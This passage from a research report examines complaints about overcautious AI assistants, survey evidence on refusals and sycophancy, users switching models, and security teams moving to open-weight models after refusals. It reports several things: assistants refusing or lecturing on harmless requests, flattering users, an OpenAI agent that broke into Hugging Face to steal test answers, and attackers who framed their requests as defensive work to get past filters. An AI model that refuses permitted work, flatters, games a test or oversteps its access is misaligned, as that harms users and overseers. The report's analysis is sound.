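The participants were active Claude users, so people who had left in irritation are mostly missing. Anthropic ran the interviewer on its Free, Pro and Max plans but not on Claude for Work or the API, which leaves out many people who use Claude through an employer. Both gaps probably make the figure too low. Some participants may also have been reluctant to criticize Claude to Claude. On the other hand, Anthropic uses the answers to improve its models, so anyone who wanted looser filters had a good reason to say so. The figure also isn't about Claude alone, because people talked about AI in general and Anthropic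 removed the names of rival products from what it published.

The article doesn't show whether experts complain about overrestriction more than other people do. It gives regional figures for several other concerns (17% of Western Europeans worried about surveillance and privacy, against 7% of East Asians) and compares occupations on some questions, but it does neither for overrestriction. A comparison of occupations would be rough because Claude recorded a person's job only if it came up. The interviews took place six months before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its sensitive biology and cybersecurity filters.

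### Scientists had a different main complaint

Before the large study, Anthropic (2025) tested the same interviewer on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. It recruited participants through websites that pay people for small tasks, though all of them had another main occupation. The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers instructed the interviewer to find out what kept scientists from using AI more, so scientists troubled by refusals had a chance to say so.

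Concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews with scientists, and the technical limits of current systems came up in 27%. A mathematician said they had saved no time once they had checked the AI's output. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail "kind of defeats the purpose" of using an agent. Refusals are not among the main barriers Anthropic describes.

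This is decent evidence that most scientists cared more about correct answers than about permissive ones. But we can learn little from it about the fields where filters block the most, because the 125 scientists came from more than 50 disciplines and can't have included many virologists or security professionals.

Another reason not to read too much into the ranking is that the scientists mostly used AI for writing, reviewing literature and debugging code, which seldom sets off a safeguard. They didn't trust it with the core of their research. A toxicologist who thinks a model is too unreliable to help design an experiment won't find out whether it would have refused. As models improve and scientists give them harder work, refusals could become a bigger obstacle even if the filters stay the same.

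### What condescension consists of

Small studies and individual complaints can't show how common the problem is, but they are better than percentages at showing what bothers people.

The most detailed accounts come from *Beyond the Single Turn*, the study of refusals in mental health support. These refusals are often paternalistic in the strict sense. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 American users and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

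One man, chatting with an assistant about getting older, said he used to manage a couple of drinks but now a single one made him tired. The assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice, and he felt "infantilized" by the suggestion that he might not know doctors exist. The assistant no longer seemed to be on his side, so he also began to wonder what the company would do with what he had told it.

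ChatGPT told a woman who used it as a spiritual guide that it couldn't break curses for her. Her reaction was "I certainly hope you don't!" She had been thinking about ritual uses of a prayer and hadn't asked it to break a curse.

Grush (2026), a writer for Android Authority who had long preferred Claude to other chatbots, describes something similar in *I used to love Claude*. He was working on a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude objected to presenting such material as fact, although only the aliens did so and the writings might turn out to be forged. Grush explained this several times, but Claude still refused, as though he were trying to manipulate it.

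When Grush sent the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude went along with the story without comment. That made the first refusal harder to respect, because an objection based on principle should have applied both times. He was testing Sonnet 5, which also had the highest over-refusal rate of the Claude models compared earlier. His impression that newer models push back more is based only on his own prompts, and he found that Claude often handled sensitive subjects without trouble.

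A third complaint is that assistants give advice instead of doing the task. In *Product feedback about unsolicited advice*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking ChatGPT for help drafting a text, based on the user's belief that a dating website was using automated tactics to keep people engaged. ChatGPT gave opinions about what the user should and shouldn't say, and the two argued for more than an hour. The post doesn't include the request, so readers can't judge whether ChatGPT had a point. The user objected that ChatGPT overruled them while knowing nothing about their circumstances. That objection applies more widely, because an assistant usually knows less than the user about why the user is asking.

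A user who is misread like this goes without an answer and also has to explain himself, sometimes repeatedly, to an assistant that has already misjudged him. An expert who sees an assistant misunderstand a plain request has reason to doubt its other judgments, so complaints about overcaution and unreliability are partly about the same problem.

*Beyond the Single Turn* describes a woman with a disability who spends far more time with chatbots than most people do. Frequent use changed what she wanted from a refusal. The first blunt refusals made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them to gentle changes of subject because she at least knew that something she had written had triggered the refusal. She had learned to recognize the stock phrases in the gentler replies, and said they "camouflaged" the refusal and polluted the voice that was supposed to support her.

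Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had the opposite preference, but they had no history with the chatbot. One woman's view suggests that heavy users will be harder to placate with vagueness, because they have more chances to notice it, but it doesn't overturn the experiment.

The users in the mental health study took refusals more as judgments about whether they had done something wrong than as statements of policy. One woman liked that Replika, a companion app, said it was still learning how to talk about a topic. Chatbot Arena voters likewise judged refusals that cited a limitation less harshly than refusals on ethical grounds. But if the app is really following a rule, the excuse that it is still learning is false. Another user suggested that the AI say it makes mistakes and doesn't want one to hurt the user, which avoids this problem.

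### What clinicians would have asked

The professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* discussed refusals that users had reported. In one, someone had asked an AI where to find methamphetamine. A clinician understood why the assistant declined, but said she would have asked a patient, "what are you seeking from this?" She imagined a tenant whose landlord would overlook the rent in exchange for the drug. That person's most urgent problem might be housing, which a refusal would never reveal.

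Another professional explained that clinicians assess suicide risk by asking whether the person has a plan, then whether the means are at hand, and whether the person has attempted suicide before. Each yes raises the level of concern. Clinicians may also ask the person to rate their intent from one to five. They decide what to do next based on the answers, whereas an assistant that responds to any mention of suicide with the same helpline number has skipped the assessment. Users wanted something similar in everyday conversations. The man who had mentioned his drinking suggested that the assistant say what it thought he meant and ask whether that was right.

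Unlike the users, the clinicians generally supported sending people to human help, because nobody can predict how someone in distress will interpret an AI's answer. One psychologist concluded that there was no sure way to make the AI's response ethical, so deferring to professionals was the best default. Another clinician worried that merely giving people a crisis number could make them feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". She would ask whether the person would rather call or text a crisis line, which leaves them a choice.

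In the survey, participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave them 4.07 on average, almost exactly neutral, and users gave them 3.64. The sample was small and the ratings varied widely, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, so ordinary refusals might get higher ratings.

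Both groups thought refusals did more good in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center. The woman who preferred blunt refusals did not trust the American crisis line because she feared that calling it could bring the police to her door. Anger in the moment is therefore a poor test of whether a protective refusal was justified. Whether the advice was standard is also a poor test, since the same referral helped one person and was of no use to another.

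A therapist who has to break a client's trust can work to regain it. One psychologist said that clients often get upset when she reports a risk of suicide, and may vow never to tell her anything again, but that the relationship can recover. She doubted that an AI could regain a client's trust in this way.

### Why forums can't give a rate

People usually post on forums when something has gone wrong, not when an assistant has answered 40 questions about pharmacology without a lecture. Even an exact count of complaints wouldn't give a complaint rate without the total number of conversations. The count would also rise whenever a product gained users or a complaint went viral.

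Polls of self-selected readers have the same weakness. In a poll in Grush's article that drew 168 votes, 36% said Claude had become far too preachy, 14% had noticed a problem once or twice, and 39% had no problems. But people who open an article about Claude getting worse are more likely than others to think it has.

FLARE Collective (2026), an advocacy group for people with AI companions, reports in *Anthropic Just Surveyed ~81,000 People About AI* that 95% of the 60 people in its own survey wanted less censorship and fewer guardrails. That is eight times the share who raised overrestriction in Anthropic's interviews. Much of the gap must come from who answered. Some of it comes from the question, because many people who wouldn't bring up guardrails themselves will say they want fewer when asked.

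There appears to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked a random sample of users directly about refusals. The closest is a poll of people who use AI for personal purposes, such as advice, entertainment and company when they are lonely. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 such Americans in May for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. After using AI, 17% often or sometimes felt judged, and 77% often or sometimes felt better. Only 4% said their chatbot at times hurt their feelings.

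Someone may feel judged just from having confided a secret, even if they weren't lectured. In the written answers, one person reported being tempted to discuss sex with the AI but said the guardrails prevented it. That person met a restriction but may not have felt judged. Forty-seven percent of respondents regularly used more than one chatbot, so some could take a refused question to another.

Comparisons of heavy and light users are even scarcer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one, from a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. It defines heavy users as people who used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month, a much lower threshold than many times a day. Heavy users were twice as likely as light users to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (29% against 14%). They were no more likely to think that the government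 regulates AI too much (6% against 8%), and 63% thought it regulates AI too little.

Frequent use doesn't seem to turn people against rules for AI. This is weak evidence about overcaution, because someone can want both strict laws for AI companies and an assistant that doesn't lecture. General surveys would also probably include too few experts to measure their views. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026), so a sample of 1,000 would include some 250 daily users but perhaps no toxicologists.

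### The complaint that assistants agree too much

In the Elon survey, 35% of respondents said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, twice the share who felt judged. But the questions differed. Respondents ticked excessive agreement on a list of things AI ever seems to do, whereas they had to say how often they felt judged. In Anthropic's interviews, the two complaints were about equally common, at 11.7% and 10.8%, a gap too small to mean much given the likely coding errors.

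Flattery from an AI can do serious harm. One American told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude had reinforced their mistaken view of family problems and "should have been more critical of me". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concerns people in general, not just those already vulnerable to delusion. It found that flattering AI made people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI.

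Experts have another reason to dislike it. A chemical engineer in Anthropic's study of professionals became skeptical of AI's answers after noticing that they changed with the phrasing of the question. If an assistant endorses 90% of a user's correct claims and 90% of the mistaken ones, the user can't use its endorsement to tell which claims are correct.

Complaint counts probably understate sycophancy more than they do refusals. People notice a flat refusal, but agreement is pleasant and they may mistake it for good judgment. In the Elon survey, 55% of respondents said AI validated their feelings, and many of them presumably liked that, but one respondent called AI dangerous because it "validates almost every feeling or idea".

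FLARE Collective's respondents suggest that what users want is not contradictory, and that a developer can address one complaint without causing the other. Nearly all the respondents wanted fewer guardrails, yet 78% preferred a companion that was free to challenge them over one that performed for them. People can welcome disagreement about whether something is true and still resent being told that they shouldn't have asked. The nurse with the paracetamol question would want to know if she had miscalculated a dose, but she doesn't want to be advised to consult a healthcare professional.

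Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards after the US government called Fable 5 a security risk, and that this made Claude harder to work with. Training against sycophancy might have had the same effect if it taught the model to push back without teaching it when a user was wrong, a mistake developers could easily make. Grush's examples fit either explanation.

The distinction is hardest to apply when people ask for advice about their own lives. Anthropic examined 37,657 conversations in which users sought guidance from Claude, and more than three quarters were about health, careers, relationships or money. A user who describes a quarrel with a partner gives only one side. Claude may encourage an unfair view of the partner if it accepts that account, but questioning it may mean correcting someone who knows more about what happened.

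## Do users switch assistants because of overcaution?

Some users say publicly that they left an assistant because of its refusals and lectures. Surveys and usage data can't show how many users leave for this reason, and they give more support to other reasons for choosing an assistant, such as price, habit and how well it does a particular job.

"Switching" can mean several things. A toxicologist whose question is blocked might complain online, say in a survey that she intends to leave, use a second assistant for toxicology, or cancel. Many people only complain, so complaints are weak evidence of cancellations. Cancellations are also weak evidence that users are moving to less-safeguarded models, since someone who cancels might choose a mainstream rival with similar filters.

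### Complaints and stated intentions

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 people in late 2025, recruited mostly through Reddit and professional networks. About 80% of those who described their habits used AI chat daily, so they were closer to heavy users than most samples. Of the 170 people who said what frustrated them most, 15.3% named censorship, which included over-refusal and blocks on creative writing. Invented facts were the most common answer, at 22.4%, and 8.8% named usage limits.

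Respondents directed a disproportionate share of the censorship complaints at ChatGPT and Claude, yet both also had some of the highest satisfaction ratings, at 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5. Grok, which xAI promotes as less restricted, scored 3.50. The gap is too small to show that people like Grok less, but people can evidently resent an assistant's refusals and still rate it as highly as any other.

The survey asked how people would respond to a 25% price rise, but not whether refusals would make them leave. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 44% said they would keep their plan, 20% would switch to a competitor, and 14.5% would stop using AI tools entirely. It is hard to believe that one in seven paying users would give up AI over an extra $5 a month on a $20 subscription, and people are probably no better at predicting how they would react to refusals. This is another reason to be wary of the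 stated intentions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

### How people divide their work between assistants

The best evidence on how ordinary users choose an assistant comes from Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, recruiting them through Prolific and weighting their answers to match the country's AI users by age and education. A person's *main* assistant is the one they give most of their tasks to.

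| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users who make it their main one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

(The last column divides the third by the second.)

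Claude is the main assistant for only 7% of users overall but for 33% of people's coding, so some people must use it for code and another assistant for other tasks. About four in five users had tried a second assistant, and 43% deliberately used different assistants for different kinds of task. In Awan's sample, 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months.

A refusal is a small obstacle for someone who already has two assistants open, because they can paste the same question into the other one. But most people who use several assistants probably don't do so because of refusals. Awan and colleagues found that Claude users who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude (a correlation of −0.39 among 45 people), and suggest that they were looking for something better. The correlation doesn't show what they disliked about Claude.

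Zou asked people why they chose their assistant. The reported reasons were fit with their needs, habit, and switching costs. The paper reports nothing about refusals or why people had left an earlier assistant. Zou also measured which assistant people turn to when their usual one is unavailable. Asking where they turn after a refusal would be an easy way to measure how often overcaution sends people elsewhere, and whether they go to a model with weaker safeguards.

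The results on trust suggest that an assistant can be cautious and still be trusted. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT and 66% placed it above Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it. This 35-point gap was the largest for any assistant, and Zou concludes that people come to trust challengers like Claude by using them. If so, any caution users encounter in Claude doesn't outweigh what they like about it.

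But people who found Claude preachy may have stopped using it before the survey, and people who already trusted it may have been more willing to try it. Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't show whether use raises trust or trust leads to use. The paper also treats trust largely as confidence that a company will handle sensitive information responsibly, which a user can have while still finding the assistant condescending.

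### Grok and the open-weight models

If overcaution drove many people away, assistants with fewer restrictions, such as Grok, should be gaining users. The 26 Grok users in Awan and colleagues' study rated its content policy as their most important reason for adopting it, at 3.69 out of 5, higher than users of any other assistant rated theirs. Awan and colleagues infer that Grok attracts people who find its rivals too restrictive. That is plausible, but a sample of 26 people recruited mostly on Reddit can't establish how large this group is.

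In Zou's survey, a fifth of users had used Grok in the past month, but only one in eleven of those made it their main assistant. We would expect this pattern if people kept Grok for requests that other assistants refuse, but also if they tried it out of curiosity or used it because it is built into the social network X. Refusals aren't needed to explain the pattern, since Meta AI has about as many users as Grok and even fewer who make it their main assistant, although it has no reputation for permissiveness.

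The evidence on open-weight models comes mostly from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) of OpenRouter traffic. It found that open-weight models had gained substantial adoption and that creative roleplay was unexpectedly popular. Roleplay is the best hint in these data that overcaution drives users away from mainstream assistants, since those assistants often restrict violent or sexual fiction. But people may also choose open-weight models for roleplay because the models are cheap or easy to customize.

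Mozilla estimated in 2026 that open models handle roughly a third of AI usage but earn 4% of the revenue. This gap suggests that low prices are a big part of their appeal. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reports that free promotions inflated the token counts of some open-weight models on OpenRouter. It also reports that programming grew from 11% to more than 50% of OpenRouter's traffic during 2025. Apart from security work, programming seldom triggers safeguards.

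Some users do switch because of refusals, as security firms did when they moved to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. But the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes adoption mainly to control, privacy, security and value for money. "Control" could include freedom from a provider's filters, but it could equally mean being able to inspect a model or keep using an old version.

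The Open Source Initiative also cites Mozilla's finding that usage of the most popular open-weight models grew by more than 90% in June 2026, the month Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its sensitive filters. This is weak evidence that the filters drove the growth. A model often becomes one of the most popular by having an exceptionally good month, so growth among the leaders exaggerates the growth of open-weight models in general. New releases also attract a burst of testing regardless of what competitors do.

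Token counts have further weaknesses as a measure of switching. One coding agent left running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of short chats. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that developers can tell OpenRouter to use one model as a fallback for another, so traffic can move without anyone changing their mind. Some open-weight models, such as Airavata, are also far from permissive.

OpenRouter has better data, with records showing which models each anonymous account used each day. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses these records from January 2024 to April 2026, when about 70% of accounts used models from at least two providers. Such records could show whether accounts turned to less-safeguarded models after a filter became stricter, but the paper uses them to study the stock market instead. Its data also end before Fable 5's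 launch and cover only about 2% of the world's AI traffic, and developers are probably overrepresented.

### Price, capability, privacy and usage limits

In an experiment in Zou's survey, people chose between imaginary subscriptions. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, and keeping human reviewers out of conversations for 29%. On average, people valued that protection at $11.20 a month, but valued keeping their conversations out of AI training at only $2.97.

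These results show that price and privacy matter, but not that they matter more than overcaution. The plans differed only in price, human review, use of conversations for training, and sponsored answers, so nobody could choose a plan because it refused less. A future experiment could also vary the number of harmless requests each plan refuses per month, to estimate what people would pay to avoid a refusal and to compare experts with everyone else.

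People have a reason to switch whenever a more capable model comes out. In November 2025, Fortune reported that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, was leaving ChatGPT, which he had used daily for three years, for Google's new Gemini 3. People can also stay with an assistant whose caution annoys them because it is capable. Awan's respondents rated Claude 4.00 out of 5 for technical tasks, the highest score any assistant got for any kind of task. This probably explains much of Claude's large share of coding use.

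Usage limits are harder to separate from overcaution. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog critical of AI, collects complaints by programmers on the forum Hacker News during one week in August. Several had canceled subscriptions to Claude or to the coding tool Cursor. They complained about prices, limits, unannounced model changes and unreliable apps. One complaint was that a downgraded model had used up the customer's allowance on refusals and lectures. For that customer, overcaution and the usage limit made each other worse, because each refusal used up part of a paid allowance as well as time.

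The programmers mostly described moving to DeepSeek or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but Codex comes from a company with extensive safeguards. So even if they had all left because of refusals, only some of the moves would count as displacement.

News articles about people leaving Claude also mix the reasons together. *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* (Adorno, 2026) lists lecturing alongside usage limits, weak image and video features, and a hidden watermark that Anthropic announced in August 2026 for text from future models. Some users said they were canceling over the watermark, although EU rules require all the major AI companies to mark their output. Adorno gives no numbers for any of these reasons.

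*Claude by Anthropic* (2026), from the review-tracking site Unstar, counted 47 negative Claude reviews on Google Play in 48 hours in September, 3.4 times the usual rate. Reviewers often mentioned both usage limits and oversensitive filters. But they are a tiny fraction of Claude's users, and some may have kept their subscriptions.

### What happened when companies changed their products

A sudden change to a product can serve as a natural experiment, because it alters how much overcaution users encounter through no choice of their own. But AI companies rarely change one thing at a time, which makes the effect of overcaution hard to isolate.

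In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to MarketingProfs, Reddit users criticized the new model's "flat" tone, some canceled their subscriptions, and OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. These users complained mainly about personality and creativity, not caution.

The following month, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI meant this to protect the user, so it was paternalistic in the strict sense. The reasoning model was at least as capable, so the switch wasn't a downgrade. Users still protested, especially those attached to GPT-4o. But many of them were already angry that OpenAI had taken that model away in August, so even a count of their cancellations wouldn't show how many were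 due to the routing.

A rise in subscriptions after a release advertised as less preachy would be poor evidence that overcaution had driven customers away. If it had, some of them should come back, but a new model is usually more capable as well, and the advertising may attract people who never noticed the preaching.

The Gemini app seems at first to offer clearer evidence. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that an update around August 26, 2026 made the app's filters much stricter without announcement. Users reported that the app blocked fiction involving blood and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The blog also reports that the app's Play Store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars, citing the app-tracking company MWM.

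The 3.86 figure is second-hand and is unlikely to be the app's overall rating. Before the update, the app averaged 4.57 stars from 40.7 million ratings, according to AppGoblin's *Google Gemini*, and was getting about 650,000 new ratings a week. In a simple average, lowering that to 3.86 would take about 10 million one-star ratings. Google gives recent ratings more weight, so the rating can fall faster, but a drop this large within two weeks would still be surprising.

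More likely, the figure describes only new reviews. MWM's *Market intelligence* mostly compares the average review rating of one version of an app with that of the previous version. People who write a review just after an update are often annoyed by the update. MWM lists many falls of 0.7 to 1.1 stars, for apps as different as Netflix, Strava and Microsoft Outlook. MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports a fall of 0.79 stars for Gemini's iPhone app in June. MWM blamed that fall on invented facts and lost image-editing tools, not filters.

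Ratings can fall even when an app hasn't changed. *Google Play Ratings and Review drop down* (2026), by the app-monitoring company AppFollow, describes a Play Store fault that removed up to 60–80% of some apps' ratings and reviews, mostly positive ones, in spring 2026.

Gemini users also had other reasons to be unhappy that summer. In early August, *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (Shapiro, 2026) described complaints about endless loops of text, replies in the wrong language and tighter usage limits. Later that month, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026*, 2026), so any change in satisfaction could reflect the new model as well as the filters.

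In July, before Gemini's filters changed, the Google vice president Josh Woodward asked on X what the app still did badly and got more than 1,700 replies, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026). Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) lists the leading requests as more reliable links to Google's office apps, better use of tools and better organization of chats. Some people evidently objected to restrictions, because Google said it would keep its limits on images of celebrities. If Woodward asked again now and filters were the top complaint, that would suggest the update mattered, but not that people left because of it.

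Departures from October onwards would be even harder to interpret, because Google removed the newer models from free accounts and the Pro models from its $4.99 plan that month (Walker, 2026, *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*).

### How to measure the effect on churn

A cleaner natural experiment came in August 2026, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters without changing the model. The watermark announcement came the same month, but it concerned Claude users in general, while the looser filters mattered mainly to people with biology questions. Anthropic could remove most of the watermark's effect by comparing those people with other Claude users.

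This method is called *difference-in-differences*. It takes the change among people affected by a new policy and subtracts the change among similar people who weren't affected. Here is an invented example in which a filter becomes stricter:

| Group | Monthly churn before | Monthly churn after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users hit by the stricter filter | 6.0% | 7.5% | +1.5 points |
| Other users | 6.0% | 6.4% | +0.4 points |
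| Effect of the filter | | | +1.1 points |

Monthly churn rose by 1.5 points among users affected by the filter. It also rose by 0.4 points among unaffected users, perhaps because a competitor released a better model, which leaves 1.1 points attributable to the filter. That is 1,100 extra departures a month for every 100,000 affected users. If 30% of those who leave because of the filter choose a less-safeguarded model, 330 users move to one each month, a displacement of 0.33 points.

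Outside firms can estimate an assistant's overall churn from card payments, but they can't see which users encountered a filter. No developer appears to have published separate churn rates for users who did and didn't encounter one, or the share of the extra departures that go to less-safeguarded models. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the true displacement is closer to 0.33 points or to zero.

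The calculation assumes that churn would have changed equally in both groups if the filter had stayed the same. This assumption might fail if, for example, a competitor released a model that was especially good at biology. Unaffected users might also leave after reading about the filter, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

A developer would also have to be careful about which users it counts as affected by a new filter. Someone who cancels on the first day of the month has hardly any chance to encounter the filter, while someone who stays and asks 500 questions has many. Grouping users by whether they encountered it after the change would therefore put loyal heavy users in the affected group and hide some of the damage. It would be better to run the new filter over the previous month's conversations and group users by what it would have blocked.

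Public surveys are far too small to measure an effect of this size. The margin of error on the 1.1-point estimate would be about 3 points either way with 1,000 users in each group, and about 0.3 points with 100,000 in each.

The 30% would be the hardest number to get. In the example, 7.5% of affected users leave each month, but 6.4% would have left anyway, so about 85% of exit survey respondents would have left without the filter. They could go to quite different places than the users the filter drove away. A developer could avoid this problem by following a sample of users from both groups and applying the same subtraction to the share who leave for a less-safeguarded model. The sample would also need to include people who stay, since some of them will take only their blocked questions elsewhere.

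## What do professionals do when an assistant refuses them?

In the best-documented cases, professionals took the blocked task to another model, usually an open-weight one. Others reworded the request or started again in a new conversation. Most of the cases come from cybersecurity, and they overrepresent people who found a model that worked, because those people have more to write about than people who gave up, and sometimes have a product to sell.

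### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later explained that its own models had done this during a test of their hacking skills, for which it had reduced their usual refusals. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried frontier models hosted by commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. So staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on Hugging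 Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually expect.

Running the model in-house also kept the attacker data and the credentials in the log inside the company. Some companies would keep such work in-house for that reason alone. But Hugging Face tried the hosted models first, so it was the refusals that made it switch.

The disclosure doesn't name the models that refused. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, and quotes a second, longer report by Hugging Face, which Willison (2026) linked to on July 28 under the title *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. If TechTarget is right, the model downgrade would not have helped, because Anthropic sends requests to Opus when Fable's filters block them.

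It is hard to tell how much damage the refusals did. In *The safety penalty*, an August article, Cisco's threat-research group Talos says that changing models delayed the response, but Hugging Face gives no figure for the lost time. The refusals didn't affect detection, because Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring had already detected the attack. By the time OpenAI's staff got in touch, Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with open models. A company without an open model ready would have fared worse, and Hugging Face advises others to choose and test one before they need it.

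Hugging Face adds in the disclosure that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its experience on to the providers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further and called for "more powerful models without restrictions" for all defenders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story. Delangue's business depends on open-source AI, as Forlini points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026).

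OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was using open models, but the reason comes only from Hugging Face. Its account is still easy to believe. Reuters notes that Fable 5 passes cybersecurity queries to an older model and that OpenAI designed protections into GPT-5.6 Sol to block cyber work. OpenAI also responded to the incident by admitting Hugging Face to its verified access program. Few other applicants can expect to get in so quickly, because OpenAI's own models had just attacked Hugging Face.

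### Why the filters struggle with security work

Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Better tuning would only partly solve this. Suppose an investigator finds a strange command in a log and asks an assistant what it does. A useful reply explains which flaw the command exploits and why it works. A criminal who found the same command on a hacking forum would ask the same question and want the same reply. The two people differ in who they are and what they will do next, but neither is in the text of the request.

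An investigator can explain why she needs help, but a criminal can invent a similar explanation. AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches tricked models by presenting the tasks as legitimate defensive work. A filter that accepted such claims would soon stop very few attackers.

Careful wording doesn't always help either. Anthropic explains on a help page that its checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and content from connected apps. A request as innocent as "summarize this log" can therefore be blocked because of text an attacker left in the log. Without such broad checks, anyone could hide a forbidden request in an attachment. But the checks also make blocks most likely for people whose job is to read dangerous material.

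Some parts of an investigation are easier to tell apart from an attack than others. A list of the machines an intruder entered is of little use to the next intruder, but a clear explanation of a working exploit could be very useful. A filter that scored only the assistant's reply could let the list through. A filter that also scores the input will tend to block both, because the user submits the same log for either request.

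These restrictions exist to protect other people, so they are not strictly paternalistic, even if they may feel patronizing. Developers also had reasons to fear being too lenient. Forlini writes that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5, after reports that someone had found a way around its cyber safeguards. A month later David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, cited the Hugging Face case as proof that such safeguards "impaired defensive security".

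### Refusals to check one's own code

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online course provider Coursera, had a similar experience within weeks. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes his team's security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he had just released with a colleague. The team tried two coding agents. Claude Code, running Fable 5, flagged the request and proposed continuing with a weaker model. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible lines of attack fairly well, then refused to continue. The team finished the review by using OpenWorker itself to run GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model.

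Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so anyone could download it and send Claude an identical request, and Claude couldn't tell from the code whether the sender wrote it. A stronger argument is that the refusal achieved little, since an attacker could have run GLM-5.2 on the same code.

Ng's letter is good evidence that the refusals moved the work to open-weight models, but weaker evidence that those models did the work well, because he doesn't report which flaws they found and didn't try the weaker Claude model for comparison. He writes that the review gave his team confidence in the system's security, but a review that missed every flaw could have done the same.

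Ng also has a stake in the story. He campaigns for open models, and a security review that closed products refused and OpenWorker completed is good advertising for OpenWorker. In an earlier letter about Hugging Face, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he welcomed a clear example of the value of open models when he thought lobbying against them was at its most intense. He thinks models should refuse to give detailed directions for harming oneself or others, or for clearly criminal acts, but he objects to restrictions that block defenders by mistake.

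Anthropic has since moved some way towards him by letting every user of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but complaints continued. In November a senior product engineer described asking Claude Code for easy ways to make a product more secure. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), Claude found an oversight that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work.

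A block at that point hinders defenders and does little to stop attackers. Claude had already revealed where the flaw is, which is mainly what an attacker wants to know, and only a defender needs the repair. A filter can cause this if it reacts to the word "vulnerability" or to a growing amount of security material in the conversation without considering the next step.

The engineer also asked whether published exploits could be adapted to attack the product. That request is harder to grant, because a full answer would amount to a working attack. Claude suggested an older model, but techtipsy complains that that model resists such work too. Anthropic offers verified access to people in this position, but the engineer objected to the identity check, the wait and the data terms.

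### Rewording the request

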